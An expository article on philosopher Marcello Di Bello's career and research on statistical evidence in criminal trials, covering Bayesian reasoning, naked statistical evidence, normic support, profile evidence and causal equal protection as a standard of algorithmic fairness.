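# Marcello Di Bello: a philosopher of legal evidence and his turn to algorithmic decision-making

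## Education, academic posts and the question behind the research

Marcello Di Bello is a philosopher at Arizona State University who works on evidence, probability and the law. In much of his research, he asks when a court, or anyone else with power over people, may use figures about a group to judge one member of it. A forensic laboratory can know how many people in a city share a blood type, and a court service can know how many defendants with a certain record fail to appear for trial. Even if these figures are perfectly reliable, it is hard to explain what they entitle anyone to conclude about an individual defendant, who either did the thing or did not.

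Di Bello first asked this question about criminal trials and later about predictive algorithms. For example, *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for directing police patrols. Arizona State University describes his interests as lying at the intersection of the philosophy of law and epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

### From Milan to Arizona

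According to his CV, Di Bello took a BA in philosophy at the Catholic University of Milan (2001–2004) and an MSc in logic at the University of Amsterdam (2005–2007). Michiel van Lambalgen supervised his Amsterdam thesis, *Formalizing Legislation in the Event Calculus* (2007), which was about law but not yet about evidence. In it, Di Bello translated a sample of the Italian citizenship law into a logical language that computer scientists had designed for everyday reasoning about actions and change. The language has terms for momentary events and lasting states. An event starts a state, which continues until another event ends it. This suits citizenship rather well, since a person acquires it on a particular day and keeps it unless something happens to take it away. Given the rules and a list of events, a program can work out whether the state holds on a given date.

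Di Bello thought such a translation could expose ambiguities in a legal text, let the drafters of a law check by computer whether its provisions are consistent, and give linguists new material. Researchers at Imperial College London had set a well-known precedent in 1986 by formalizing the British Nationality Act. Di Bello warned that the formal version would not make it possible to compute mechanically who is an Italian citizen, because applying a law takes interpretation. In a late chapter, he examined a court dispute and worked out which principles of interpretation have to be added to the formal rules to reach a conclusion or block it.

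Di Bello moved to Stanford University in 2007 and completed his PhD in philosophy there in 2013. His primary advisor was the epistemologist Krista Lawlor, and his other advisors included Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of probability, and Robert Weisberg, a scholar of criminal law. In his dissertation, *Statistics and probability in criminal trials* (Di Bello, 2013), he argued that a high probability of guilt is not enough by itself to convict. He taught a course on probability and the law in the winters of 2013 and 2014, and held a lectureship at Stanford in 2014.

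Later that year he became an assistant professor at Lehman College, part of the City University of New York, where he taught logic, legal reasoning and the philosophy of law until 2020. He spent 2016–2017 as a member of the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on a fellowship funded by the technology company Infosys. According to the Institute, his project used statistics to approach broader questions about what makes a trial fair, what the right to a defense covers, and what it takes to establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. That year he gave a talk titled "Statistics in the Courtroom: Do They Threaten the Fair Trial?" in Lausanne and Princeton. Towards the end of his time at Lehman, he published three articles on statistical evidence, two in the journal *Mind* (2019 and 2020) and one, with Collin O'Neil, in *Ethics* (2020).

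Di Bello joined Arizona State University in 2020 as an assistant professor in the School of Historical, Philosophical and Religious Studies. *Who's new at the School of Historical, Philosophical and Religious Studies?* (ASU News, 2020) already listed algorithmic discrimination among his interests. A CV with entries up to 2023 still lists him as an assistant professor, and he is now an associate professor.

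### The link to artificial intelligence and law

In the field of artificial intelligence and law, computer scientists, lawyers and some philosophers build formal models of legal rules and arguments. Di Bello has been connected with the field since he was a student. Joost Breuker, a member of his thesis committee, was his co-author on *The LKIF core ontology of basic legal concepts*, a paper for a workshop at Stanford on 4 June 2007, nine days before Di Bello defended the thesis in Amsterdam.

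An ontology, in this sense, is a set of definitions precise enough for a program to draw inferences from them. Developers of legal software had stored their knowledge of the law in different formats, and Hoekstra, Breuker and colleagues (2007), in *LOAIT07 Proceedings*, wanted a common vocabulary that would let one system use the knowledge stored in another. They asked each partner in their European project for its top twenty legal concepts and added terms from textbooks and other literature, for a total of about 250. Because that was too many to model, the partners rated every term on five scales, including abstractness and relevance to law, and the team used the scores to cut the list to 50. The definitions record how the concepts are related. For instance, an obligation and a prohibition are two ways of stating the same rule, since a duty to keep to the right is a ban on doing anything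 else. The team tested the vocabulary by using it to formalize a European Union directive on driving licences.

All this concerned the content of legal rules. Di Bello has regularly worked with Bart Verheij, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Groningen, on the separate problem of how a court establishes what happened. Verheij was a resident fellow at CodeX, the center for legal informatics at Stanford Law School, in 2013–2014, and the two men held a symposium there on 30 May 2014, "Trial With and Without Mathematics". In their announcement (CodeX, 2014), the organizers asked, among other things, whether mathematics is relevant in law at all. They acknowledged that numbers had helped to separate the innocent from the guilty but had also contributed to miscarriages of justice.

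According to Schachtman Law's *Stanford Conference on Mathematics in Court*, sceptics featured prominently in the program. The philosopher Susan Haack spoke against legal probabilism, the project of using probability theory to analyse and improve the weighing of evidence and decisions at trial. William Thompson, a criminologist, discussed how forensic scientists should explain their findings to juries. Di Bello commented on a talk by Ronald Allen, a law professor who also criticises probabilistic accounts of proof.

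Two workshops followed, each alongside the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law. The first was in San Diego on 12 June 2015. Di Bello (2015) invited papers on standards of proof, trial practices such as cross-examination, and the nature of legal reasoning in *Studying Evidence in the Law*. The second was at King's College London on 16 June 2017. Its call for papers, IAAIL's *Workshop on Evidence & Decision Making in the Law* (2017), gave the theme as how to move from establishing the facts to deciding what to do about them, which involves balancing accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

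Di Bello and Verheij guest-edited the London papers as a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2020. One of the eight contributions they summarize is close to Di Bello's own question. Valerie Gray Hardcastle and her collaborators examined appellate criminal cases in which courts had referred to brain research. Such research typically describes a group, and a judge has to decide what it implies for one defendant. Di Bello and Verheij (2019) report in *Evidence & decision making in the law* that Hardcastle's team found judges often assign culpability in ways that depart from what the science of human decision-making would support. This is a problem for anyone building formal models of legal decisions, because a model that accurately represents what judges do will reproduce their biases.

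Di Bello and Verheij had also written a long handbook chapter together, *Evidential Reasoning* (2018), which came partly out of the Princeton year. It compares three ways of handling the evidence in a criminal case. The first is to lay the evidence out as arguments, with reasons for and against each conclusion. Suppose a witness testifies that she saw the suspect at the scene. DNA from the scene that does not match him is a reason to think he was not there. Bad lighting is a different sort of objection, since it weakens her testimony without giving any reason to think he was somewhere else. The second way is to assign probabilities, which are better for measuring how strong a piece of evidence is. The third is to compare whole scenarios of the crime, which helps when the case file is large. Di Bello and Verheij think none of these methods is well suited to settle, on its own, when there is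 enough evidence to convict.

### Statistical evidence, Bayes' theorem and two kinds of error

Statistical evidence uses the frequency of a trait or act in a group as evidence about a person. *Legal Probabilism* (2021), Di Bello and Rafal Urbaniak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a notorious example, the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. The couple matched a description of the robbers. The prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume frequencies for the features in the description, such as 1 in 10 for a black man with a beard, 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car and 1 in 10 for a yellow convertible. Multiplying all six figures gave a chance of 1 in 12 million that a random couple would have every feature, and the jury convicted the Collinses.

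The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968. Nobody had obtained the frequencies by a reliable method, and multiplying them makes sense only if the features are independent, which they plainly are not: many men with beards also have mustaches. But suppose the figure had been right. It would then be the probability that an innocent couple matches the description, and it is tempting to read it as the probability that a matching couple is innocent. Lawyers know this confusion as the prosecutor's fallacy. Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Its most convenient form uses odds:

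posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds compare the probabilities of guilt and innocence before the new evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of finding that evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by the probability of finding it if he is innocent. If the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and the likelihood ratio is 8, the posterior odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1 (a probability of about 67%).

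For the Collinses, the likelihood ratio would be 12 million, assuming that the guilty couple was certain to fit the description. If the prior odds of their guilt were 1 to 6 million, in a large city with little other evidence, the posterior odds are once again 2 to 1. The chance that they were innocent is then one in three, far higher than one in 12 million.

The prior probability matters a great deal, and a lawyer can go wrong by ignoring it or by considering nothing else. A blood test that matches 5% of unrelated people by coincidence and always matches the true source has a likelihood ratio of 20. If investigators have narrowed the suspects down to 100 people, all equally likely beforehand, a match makes the defendant about 17% likely to be the source. If the suspects are a whole town of 10,000, again all equally likely, a match makes him only about 0.2% likely to be the source. Even then,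 he is roughly twenty times as likely to be the source as he was before the test, so a defense lawyer would be wrong to call the match worthless.

Scholars still disagree about where the prior should come from. Critics such as Allen and Michael Pardo object that people assign such probabilities subjectively and, in the end, arbitrarily. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that these probabilities should reflect a conscientious assessment of the evidence, using real frequencies where they exist and a range of values where an exact number would be falsely precise. This gives jurors a method, but two conscientious jurors could still reach different priors.

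A very large likelihood ratio can mislead in another way. If only 1 person in 200 million shares a DNA profile, a match has a likelihood ratio of 200 million. Di Bello and Verheij stress that the match strongly supports only the claim that the defendant is the source of the trace. A reported match doesn't establish guilt, because the laboratory may have made a mistake (which happens far more often than a coincidental match), someone may have planted the trace, or the defendant may have visited the place without committing a crime there.

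Mistakes in classifying people or things come in two kinds. A fingerprint examiner makes a false positive identification if she declares that two prints have the same source when they do not, and a false negative if she declares that they have different sources when they have the same one. She might compare 100 pairs of prints, 80 in which the prints share a source and 20 in which they do not. If she declares a match in one of the 20 pairs with different sources, her false positive rate is 1 in 20, or 5%, because the rate counts mistakes only among the pairs that differ. If she fails to declare a match in 8 of the 80 pairs with the same source, her false negative rate is 8 in 80, or 10%.

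Neither error rate is the probability that a match she declares is wrong, which is what a juror needs to know. Of her 73 declared matches, one is wrong, which is under 2%. Bayes' theorem connects these figures. She declares a match in 90% of the pairs that come from the same person and 5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 18. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 80 to 20 gives odds of 72 to 1 that a declared match is correct. If most of the pairs had come from different people, the same error rates would have left far more doubt about each match.

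At a criminal trial, a false positive is the conviction of an innocent defendant and a false negative is the acquittal of a guilty one. The false positive rate is the share of innocent defendants whom courts convict. No one can calculate this rate from court records alone, because that would require an independent list of who was innocent.

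## A prisoner with a 99% probability of guilt: can statistics alone convict?

A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when ninety-nine of them attack and kill the guard. Afterwards nobody can tell which prisoner took no part, so the authorities pick one of the hundred at random and try him for murder. They can prove only that ninety-nine of the hundred did it. The legal scholar Charles Nesson published a version of this case in 1979, and it has become a standard example of naked statistical evidence, meaning group statistics that make up all or nearly all of the case against a defendant.

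The prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty. To decide whether this is enough, a court could compare the costs of its two possible mistakes. As Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), a standard of proof strikes a balance between convicting innocent people and acquitting guilty ones. Suppose a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and call the probability of guilt p. The expected cost of convicting is then 10 × (1 − p), and the expected cost of acquitting is p. Convicting is the cheaper option when

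p > 10 × (1 − p), or p > 10/11, which is about 91%.

Convicting the prisoner has an expected cost of 0.1 and acquitting him has an expected cost of 0.99, so the court should convict him. If a false conviction were a hundred times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold would rise just above 99% and he would go free. But even under that stricter rule, the court would have to convict a prisoner from a yard of 1,000 in which only one man was innocent.

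Many people would refuse to convict the prisoner on statistics alone, yet they might well convict on the word of an eyewitness, even though eyewitnesses can easily be wrong more than 1% of the time. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* (2020), cites several psychological experiments that found this preference for testimony over statistics, and asks whether anything justifies it. Some scholars think nothing does. Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics should be able to secure a conviction without any other evidence.

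The puzzle remains if we stipulate that the police investigated further and found nothing else. Without that stipulation, a practising lawyer might object that the case is absurd, because real police would question everyone in the yard and search for more evidence. Missing evidence would matter at a real trial. Jurors in one drunk-driving case reportedly acquitted because they had expected to hear a breathalyzer result and the prosecutor never mentioned one. *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence Revisited* (Allen 2020), which Di Bello commented on in draft, is one critique of building theories of evidence on hypothetical cases.

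### Fairness and the risk of error

In *Trial by Statistics*, Di Bello (2019) gives two arguments against convicting the prisoner. The first, from decision theory, is that a conviction based only on the statistics is unacceptable if the court aims to maximize expected utility and also accepts fairness constraints.

Costs alone would not be enough. The court has the same evidence against everyone in the yard, so if it can convict one prisoner, it can convict all of them. On the ten-to-one scale, convicting all hundred costs 10, because one is innocent, and acquitting all hundred costs 99. A court that only counted costs would therefore convict everybody, knowing that one of them was innocent. It could avoid that certainty by convicting only the prisoner it happened to pick, but then it would treat him worse than the ninety-nine others, against whom the evidence is equally strong. Anyone who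 finds both outcomes unacceptable needs some principle of fairness.

Di Bello's second argument is that convicting on the statistics lets the risk of mistaken conviction rise sharply, potentially too high, while convicting on DNA evidence or eyewitness testimony does not. The chance that the court is wrong about this prisoner is only 1%, but the innocent man has reason to care about the false positive rate. If prosecutors tried everyone in the yard on the same evidence, he would be convicted, so that rate would be 100%. The evidence could never clear him, because it would look the same whether or not he had joined the attack. By contrast, if an unrelated person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of matching a DNA profile, the test will clear almost every innocent person.

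A defender of the statistics could point out that prosecutors are trying only one prisoner, chosen at random, so the innocent man's chance of conviction was only 1 in 100. But his protection comes from the random draw, which prosecutors could repeat as often as they liked. Di Bello thinks both of his arguments extend to civil trials.

### What exactly did the defendant do?

In his 2013 dissertation, Di Bello argued that a prosecutor must show that guilt is highly probable and also offer a reasonably specific narrative of the crime. Using DNA evidence as his case study, he argued that statistics can be particularly problematic when they fail to support such a narrative.

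Di Bello developed the idea in *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, published in *Synthese* in 2021. He moves the killing to a factory, where a blurry video shows some workers holding the guard and others taking turns to punch him. Ninety-nine of the hundred workers took part. The police pick one, and the prosecutor has to say what that worker did, including whether he held the guard or threw punches that helped to cause the death. On the statistics, it is 99% likely that the worker took part by "doing something or other", but not at all likely that he held the guard with three other men, urged his colleagues on and then threw several punches. Di Bello thinks the justice system owes defendants an accusation of this second sort, especially in homicide cases. A bank, by contrast, can lend to someone with a 3% risk of default without settling whether she in particular will default,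 because it can adjust its interest rates to cover expected losses.

The requirement applies to testimony as well as statistics. If a witness saw the defendant run along Fifth Avenue on the day of a robbery there, her testimony is not specific enough to convict him, since it leaves open whether he robbed anyone. Statistics can sometimes be specific enough. Suppose patients die unusually often when one nurse is on duty, and the hospital assigns both shifts and patients at random. The figures do not show that the nurse caused any particular death, but Di Bello thinks they could support a charge of exposing patients to a heightened risk of death.

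Evidence can also point to one person and still not be specific enough. Feira and Viara are the only customers in a shop when an expensive dress disappears. Feira has several arrests for shoplifting and a high score on a test of compulsivity, and studies show that people like her steal 99 times out of 100 when nobody is watching. People like Viara steal once in 100. The statistics distinguish the two women, so they have what Di Bello calls person-specificity, but they lack event-specificity because they would apply equally to any other shop visit. The factory statistics have the opposite problem, since they describe one particular killing but cannot distinguish one worker from another.

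This gives Di Bello a way to defend DNA evidence. The position of the traces at the scene of a burglary can show where the burglar came in, what he took and how he left, and a match with a rare profile helps to show who he was. The same reasoning applies when police have no suspect and find one by running a profile through a database. Although the match may be the only evidence connecting the defendant with the crime, there is always other evidence about what happened. Di Bello thinks a conviction should not be problematic if the traces show in detail what happened, but the match doesn't prove guilt if someone could have left the traces innocently.

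The match could still be a coincidence. In a city of 5 million people, about ten would match a 1 in 500,000 profile by chance, so a defendant with nothing else against him would be much less likely to be guilty than the prisoner in the yard. Di Bello suggests courts could limit the acceptable chance of coincidence, or require the evidence as a whole to rule out every other suspect. He thinks the second requirement is probably too strict.

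Di Bello accepts a surprising consequence of his view. Suppose a system trained on huge amounts of data predicts that a named man will rob a particular bank at 4:30 on a particular afternoon, and how he will do it. Similar predictions have been right 99.99999% of the time. Nobody may convict him in advance, because a conviction is for something a person has done. But if the robbery then happens just as predicted, Di Bello sees no compelling reason not to convict the man on the statistics alone.

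Di Bello says there is no formula for how much detail is enough, because it depends on the crime and on what the two sides dispute. For example, it may not matter which of two tunnels a bank robber used until the defense argues that only the north tunnel was possible and that the defendant could not have been there. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. The factory case is also persuasive partly because the workers did different things. If all ninety-nine had done exactly the same thing, the prosecutor could describe the defendant's act in full. The only open question would be whether he was the hundredth man, and Di Bello would have to explain why a 99% probability does not settle it when a strong DNA match can.

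### Would his innocence need explaining?

In 2018 the philosopher Martin Smith proposed that evidence can justify a conviction only if it gives "normic support" to the defendant's guilt. This means that if the evidence were true and the defendant innocent, something would need explaining. Suppose a guard finds unpaid goods in a shopper's bag. If the shopper is innocent, there must be an explanation for how they got there. Perhaps someone planted them, or they fell in when he bumped into a shelf. In the prison yard, the defendant's innocence would need no such explanation, because one prisoner was innocent and it could just happen to be this one.

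Di Bello sees much merit in this proposal but thinks Smith's treatment of DNA evidence is a problem. In *State v Toomes*, a Tennessee rape case, police identified the defendant through a database. The chance that a random person would match was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion, depending on the reference population, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. Smith holds that such a match gives no normic support by itself, because two people can share a profile by chance. Di Bello objects that two people might also share a fingerprint pattern, or look so alike that a witness confuses them. If the mere possibility of coincidence is enough to defeat the evidence, almost nothing that courts routinely use to identify criminals could meet Smith's standard.

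He suggests repairing the theory by having courts ask whether innocence would call for an explanation given what cross-examination has revealed so far, and count a coincidental match as one possible explanation. Without this last step, a DNA match would paradoxically lose its normic support once the lawyers had ruled out framing, mislabelling and every other error except coincidence, although by then it would be stronger evidence than before. "He just happened to be the innocent one" still doesn't count as an explanation, because it only repeats that he is innocent. Di Bello thinks this also shows what is wrong with naked statistics. A defendant can attack a witness's eyesight or a laboratory's procedures, but the prisoner in the yard has no comparable flaw to look for in cross-examination and can only bring independent evidence of his own.

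In *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith keeps his original theory but concedes part of the objection. He agrees that a fingerprint match found through a database is no different from a DNA match. In 2004, a fingerprint on a bag connected with the Madrid bombings led to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Four FBI experts verified the match, and Mayfield spent two weeks in detention before Spanish police found another man whose prints fitted. Smith accepts that no one should be convicted on either kind of match without further evidence. It could be enough that the suspect lied to the police about where he was on the night of the crime.

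Smith concedes less about eyewitnesses. Suppose a woman testifies that she was having dinner with her brother when he assaulted another diner. She could be lying or deluded, but she cannot have mistaken a stranger for her brother by pure chance. Smith agrees, however, that a court should not convict on the word of a bystander who only offers a description. Many witnesses fall between these two cases. They say they recognize the defendant but cannot explain how, and Smith thinks their testimony can give normic support unless cross-examination reveals that it rests only on features many people could share.

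The example of the sister shows that Di Bello's objection was too sweeping. But his paradox partly remains, since a witness who cannot describe what she recognized may give more normic support than one who can. Smith also mentions, but does not adopt, a weaker version of his theory, which requires only that an explanation would very probably exist. If an innocent person matches, a laboratory error is far more likely than a coincidence, so this version would allow convictions on database matches and still protect the prisoner.

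### Two claims at 70% each

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, the law professors who object that probabilities at trial are arbitrary, think courts should compare explanations instead. On their theory, relative plausibility, a civil court should find for whichever side's account is more plausible. In *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (2023), they write that a paradigm shift towards this kind of theory is under way.

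One of their main arguments is the conjunction paradox. Suppose a woman sues a driver and has to prove that he was careless and that his carelessness caused her injury. In a civil case, she must show that each claim is more likely true than false. If the claims are independent and the evidence makes each one 70% likely, she has proved both and should win. But the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it is more likely than not that at least one is false.

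Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, replies that a probabilist can borrow Allen and Pardo's solution, which is to judge each side's story as a whole. A court could assign a probability to the whole story instead of testing the claims one by one. He adds that this does not solve the paradox and only shows that the two theories succeed or fail together. He is right, because a story that includes both claims still cannot be more than 49% likely. If the whole story has to pass 50%, the woman loses. She can win if the court only has to find her story more likely than the driver's, but then it may find against him when its verdict is probably wrong. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, also argues that the paradox affects both theories but does not seriously threaten the accuracy of either.

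Allen and Pardo also object that a fixed threshold can favor the party whose story is less likely. If the plaintiff's story is 40% likely and the defendant's is 20%, a 50% rule favors the defendant. Di Bello answers that the parties decide which issues to contest, and that the court should calculate probabilities within the possibilities they leave open. If the plaintiff's story is 40% likely on that basis, the other open possibilities together have a probability of 60%, and a verdict for the defendant is more likely to be right.

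He thinks plausibility and probability are compatible. Coherence, simplicity and the absence of gaps are practical guides for jurors, who cannot do a full probabilistic analysis. But a more plausible story also needs to be more probable, or there would be no reason to prefer it. Dahlman goes further in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, distinguishing twelve meanings of the word and arguing that probability can capture them all.

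### The work with Rafal Urbaniak

Rafal Urbaniak, the Gdańsk philosopher who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry on legal probabilism with Di Bello, was already working on these difficulties. In *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018) listed the conjunction paradox among the problems that probabilists must address before they can build a general model of evidence. Urbaniak also commented on drafts of Di Bello's article about Smith.

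In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two men defend legal probabilism but acknowledge that it is a minority view among legal scholars and that naked statistics are a key challenge to it. They also concede that numerical thresholds may be unusable in everyday trials, but they think thresholds can clarify the trade-off between false convictions and false acquittals.

Di Bello's objection to convicting the prisoner is compatible with all this. In the *Synthese* article he stays neutral on whether proof beyond a reasonable doubt is a probability threshold, and suggests that, in probabilistic terms, a prosecutor should show that a specific account of the crime is highly probable. That same year, according to his list of publications on PhilPeople, he published an analysis of cross-examination that uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the probabilities of many claims and pieces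 of evidence.

The encyclopedia entry illustrates such a network with the case of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998. At her murder trial, a paediatrician put the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. This was the same mistake as in the Collins case, since a shared genetic or environmental cause could have made both deaths more likely. The jury convicted her. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil later built a network for the case in which the probability of her guilt starts at about 8% and rises to 70% with the prosecution's medical evidence. Di Bello and Urbaniak consider 70% not quite enough to convict. The probability falls below 0.5% with evidence that emerged for the appeal, which showed signs of disease in the first child. The court overturned her conviction.

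## The trial of the Vue brothers: should a defendant's profile count as evidence?

In the autumn of 1992, law enforcement officers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, watched as a package from Thailand was delivered to an apartment building. It held baskets with raw opium woven into them. Lee Vue took the package inside, and officers arrested him and his brother Neng as they left a rented apartment. The package was still in the hallway, unopened. The brothers belonged to the Hmong ethnic group and had come from Laos in 1979. They lived about 235 miles away, in the Minneapolis area. They said they had rented the apartment for a third brother and two of his friends, that the friends had arranged the delivery, and that they themselves knew nothing about any opium.

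At their trial, a customs supervisor described the opium trade in the Twin Cities and, when the prosecutor asked for a percentage, estimated that 95% of the smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people. The jury convicted both brothers. In *United States of America v. Neng Vue* (1994), the Eighth Circuit found enough evidence to support the convictions but reversed them because it could not rule out that the testimony about the Hmong had affected the verdict. In the judges' view, the testimony had encouraged jurors to treat the brothers' ethnicity as evidence of guilt, which violated their rights to due process and equal protection. Each brother then pleaded guilty to one drug charge, and they received sentences of 63 and 41 months, according to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Lee Vue, United States of America v. Neng Vue* (1994).

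If the supervisor's estimate was right, the brothers' ethnicity looks like powerful evidence. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) work through the arithmetic behind this argument before rejecting it. They put the Hmong share of the population at 6%, a figure not in the court's opinion. Because smugglers are rare, about 6% of innocent people are Hmong too, so the likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 6%, or a little over 15. Suppose the package alone made the brothers 50% likely to be guilty. Multiplying even odds by 15 gives odds of 15 to 1, a probability of more than 90%.

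Di Bello's earlier article on the case gives a much larger number, 297, which is how many times more likely a Hmong person in the area was to be a smuggler than a non-Hmong person. That would be the right multiplier if exactly one of two suspects had to be guilty and only one of them was Hmong. The right number for updating the probability that a single defendant is guilty is 15.

### Equal risks for innocent defendants

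The judges objected to the use of ethnicity. In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) wanted an objection that would apply to all profile evidence, meaning any evidence that a defendant has stable traits found more often among people who commit that type of crime. Their examples include a gene variant associated with violence and a previous conviction for burglary. People with such a conviction are 125 times more likely than the general population to commit burglary. Di Bello and O'Neil assume that the statistics are accurate and that jurors weigh them correctly.

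Other scholars had argued that profile evidence weakens deterrence, because it will count against people who fit the profile whether or not they commit the crime. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that this matters only if a profile is nearly enough to convict someone by itself. They add that the argument doesn't explain why the defendant, rather than the public, has a complaint. They also don't think profile evidence necessarily fails to treat a defendant as an individual. Treating him as one means listening to any evidence that he is an exception, which he can present at his trial.

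Di Bello and O'Neil begin their own argument with an imaginary reform. Guilty defendants without a college education reoffend more often than guilty graduates, so acquitting them by mistake leads to more crime. Lawmakers might therefore give graduates twelve jurors and everyone else six, which would make the second group easier to convict. The risk to an innocent defendant without a degree might still be reasonably low. But he could complain that an innocent graduate facing the same charge is better protected, and Di Bello and O'Neil think he would be right. They conclude that innocent defendants have a right to equal protection, meaning a right not to face a higher advance risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on similar charges. They mean this as a moral right and take no position on the clause of the US Constitution with the same name.

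Profile evidence has the same effect as the smaller jury. If courts admit it, prosecutors will use it, and they can use it only against people who fit a profile. Since it raises the probability of guilt, rational jurors will convict those people more often, including the innocent ones. Lawmakers can foresee this before any particular crime. Better jurors would not remove the inequality, because it comes from weighing the evidence correctly.

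Di Bello and O'Neil argue that a convicted burglar's past choices do not justify using the profile against him. He has already been punished, and treating innocent defendants as equals means setting aside most of their past choices, perhaps all of them. They admit that this argument is less convincing for someone who chose to associate with a criminal organization. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, gives choice a much larger role. She would let the criminal justice system use a predictor only if people can control it and know that it counts against them, and if those who bear any unavoidable burdens also receive larger benefits from them.

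Equal protection also counts against profiles that help a defendant. If graduates can tell the jury that graduates rarely commit such crimes, innocent people without degrees are at a relative disadvantage. Di Bello and O'Neil would probably admit this evidence anyway, since excluding it would only make things worse for innocent graduates. The principle does not apply to the prisoner in the yard, because anyone could be in a crowd where most people committed a crime.

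### Do witnesses, traces and motives escape the objection?

Di Bello and O'Neil think equal protection does not rule out most of the evidence courts rely on, even though almost any evidence can incriminate an innocent person. Their reason is that lawmakers cannot know in advance whom a witness will describe, whose DNA will match a trace or who will have quarrelled with a future murder victim, and no type of defendant is immune from such evidence. But lawmakers do know that evidence about previous burglaries can never count against someone who has none.

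But some innocent people are more exposed to these ordinary kinds of evidence than others. Di Bello and O'Neil cite a meta-analysis in which white witnesses were 56% more likely than black witnesses to misidentify an innocent black suspect. People in high-crime areas are also more likely to be near a crime scene when a witness is looking. Di Bello and O'Neil answer that evidence which often incriminates innocent people is weaker, so rational jurors will give it less weight, and this offsets the higher risk.

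Discounting identifications from the group with more mistaken identifications may not exactly offset the higher risk to its innocent members. In an invented example, witnesses identify 80% of guilty suspects in both groups, but 20% of innocent suspects in group A and 10% in group B. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in group A and 8 in group B. Starting from even odds, an identified suspect is 80% likely to be guilty in group A and 89% likely in group B. If jurors convict above 75%, they will convict 20% of the innocent suspects in group A and 10% in group B, so the discount makes no difference. If they convict above 85%, they will convict nobody in group A but still convict 10% of the innocent suspects in group B. The risks are equal only if an identification raises the chance of conviction in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which does not happen under a fixed standard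 of proof.

Jurors also need to know the error rates, and Di Bello and O'Neil acknowledge that courts often do not provide them. Their contrast between witnesses and profiles still holds, but in a weaker form. Better information about witnesses can help narrow the gap between groups, while learning more about an accurate profile only confirms that jurors should treat people who fit it differently from those who do not.

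It is less clear whether evidence of motive is also profile evidence. Nobody can know in advance who will gain from a particular victim's death, but lawmakers can know who is in debt. If people in debt commit more robberies, and a prosecutor offers a defendant's debts as his motive for a robbery, those debts are both motive evidence and profile evidence.

### The size 10 footprint and causal equal protection

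Di Bello later decided that equal protection was "too broad". *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) gives the counterexample of a burglar who leaves size 10 footprints. Among innocent defendants, only those with size 10 feet could be mistakenly convicted on this evidence, yet using it seems perfectly fair.

The 2020 article has a reply to this, since nobody knows before the burglary which shoe size will be incriminating. The more general worry in the 2024 preprint is harder to answer. People differ in countless physical, temperamental and genetic ways, many of which will affect their chances at trial, and no court system could equalize the risks across all of them.

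Di Bello had already presented a narrower principle at a workshop in Winterthur in June 2023, with Nicolò Cangiotti and Michele Loi, both of the Polytechnic University of Milan. Their paper, *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes two kinds of evidence by their place in the chain of causes. Predictive evidence comes before the crime in that chain, as a violent childhood does if it makes a person more likely to become violent. Diagnostic evidence, such as fingerprints or a witness's memory, is produced by the crime.

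They call the new principle causal equal protection. In the 2023 abstract, using a statistical profile was unfair whatever group it picked out, although considerations such as accuracy could outweigh the unfairness. The 2024 version is limited to protected or socially salient traits, such as race, gender and class, and says that these must not cause uneven risks of misclassification. Di Bello and colleagues express this in a formula. For innocent defendants, with poverty as the trait, it requires that:

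P(convicted | do[poor], do[innocent]) = P(convicted | do[not poor], do[innocent])

Each side is the probability of a conviction under the conditions listed after the bar. Without "do", the formula would compare the conviction rates of innocent poor people and other innocent people, and any difference could reflect other things that happen to go with poverty. The do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, describes an intervention. We imagine making a person poor, regardless of what would normally determine whether they are poor, and follow only the effects of that change. The term do[innocent] keeps the person innocent, so if poverty leads some people to commit crimes and they are convicted of them, that effect does not count as unfairness in the trial.

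Another invented example shows how this works. Suppose poverty causes exposure to violence in childhood, and 60% of poor people have been exposed to it, compared with 20% of others. Courts treat exposure as evidence of guilt, so they convict 10% of innocent defendants who were exposed and 2% of those who were not. The risks for innocent defendants are:

- poor: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%
- not poor: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

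Poverty nearly doubles the risk of a mistaken conviction, which violates the principle. But suppose poverty and exposure are correlated only because they share a cause, and half of the innocent defendants are poor. Making someone poor would then not affect whether he had been exposed. The risk would be 5.2% whether defendants were made poor or not poor, so the principle would be satisfied. Courts would still convict 6.8% of innocent poor defendants and 3.6% of other innocent defendants.

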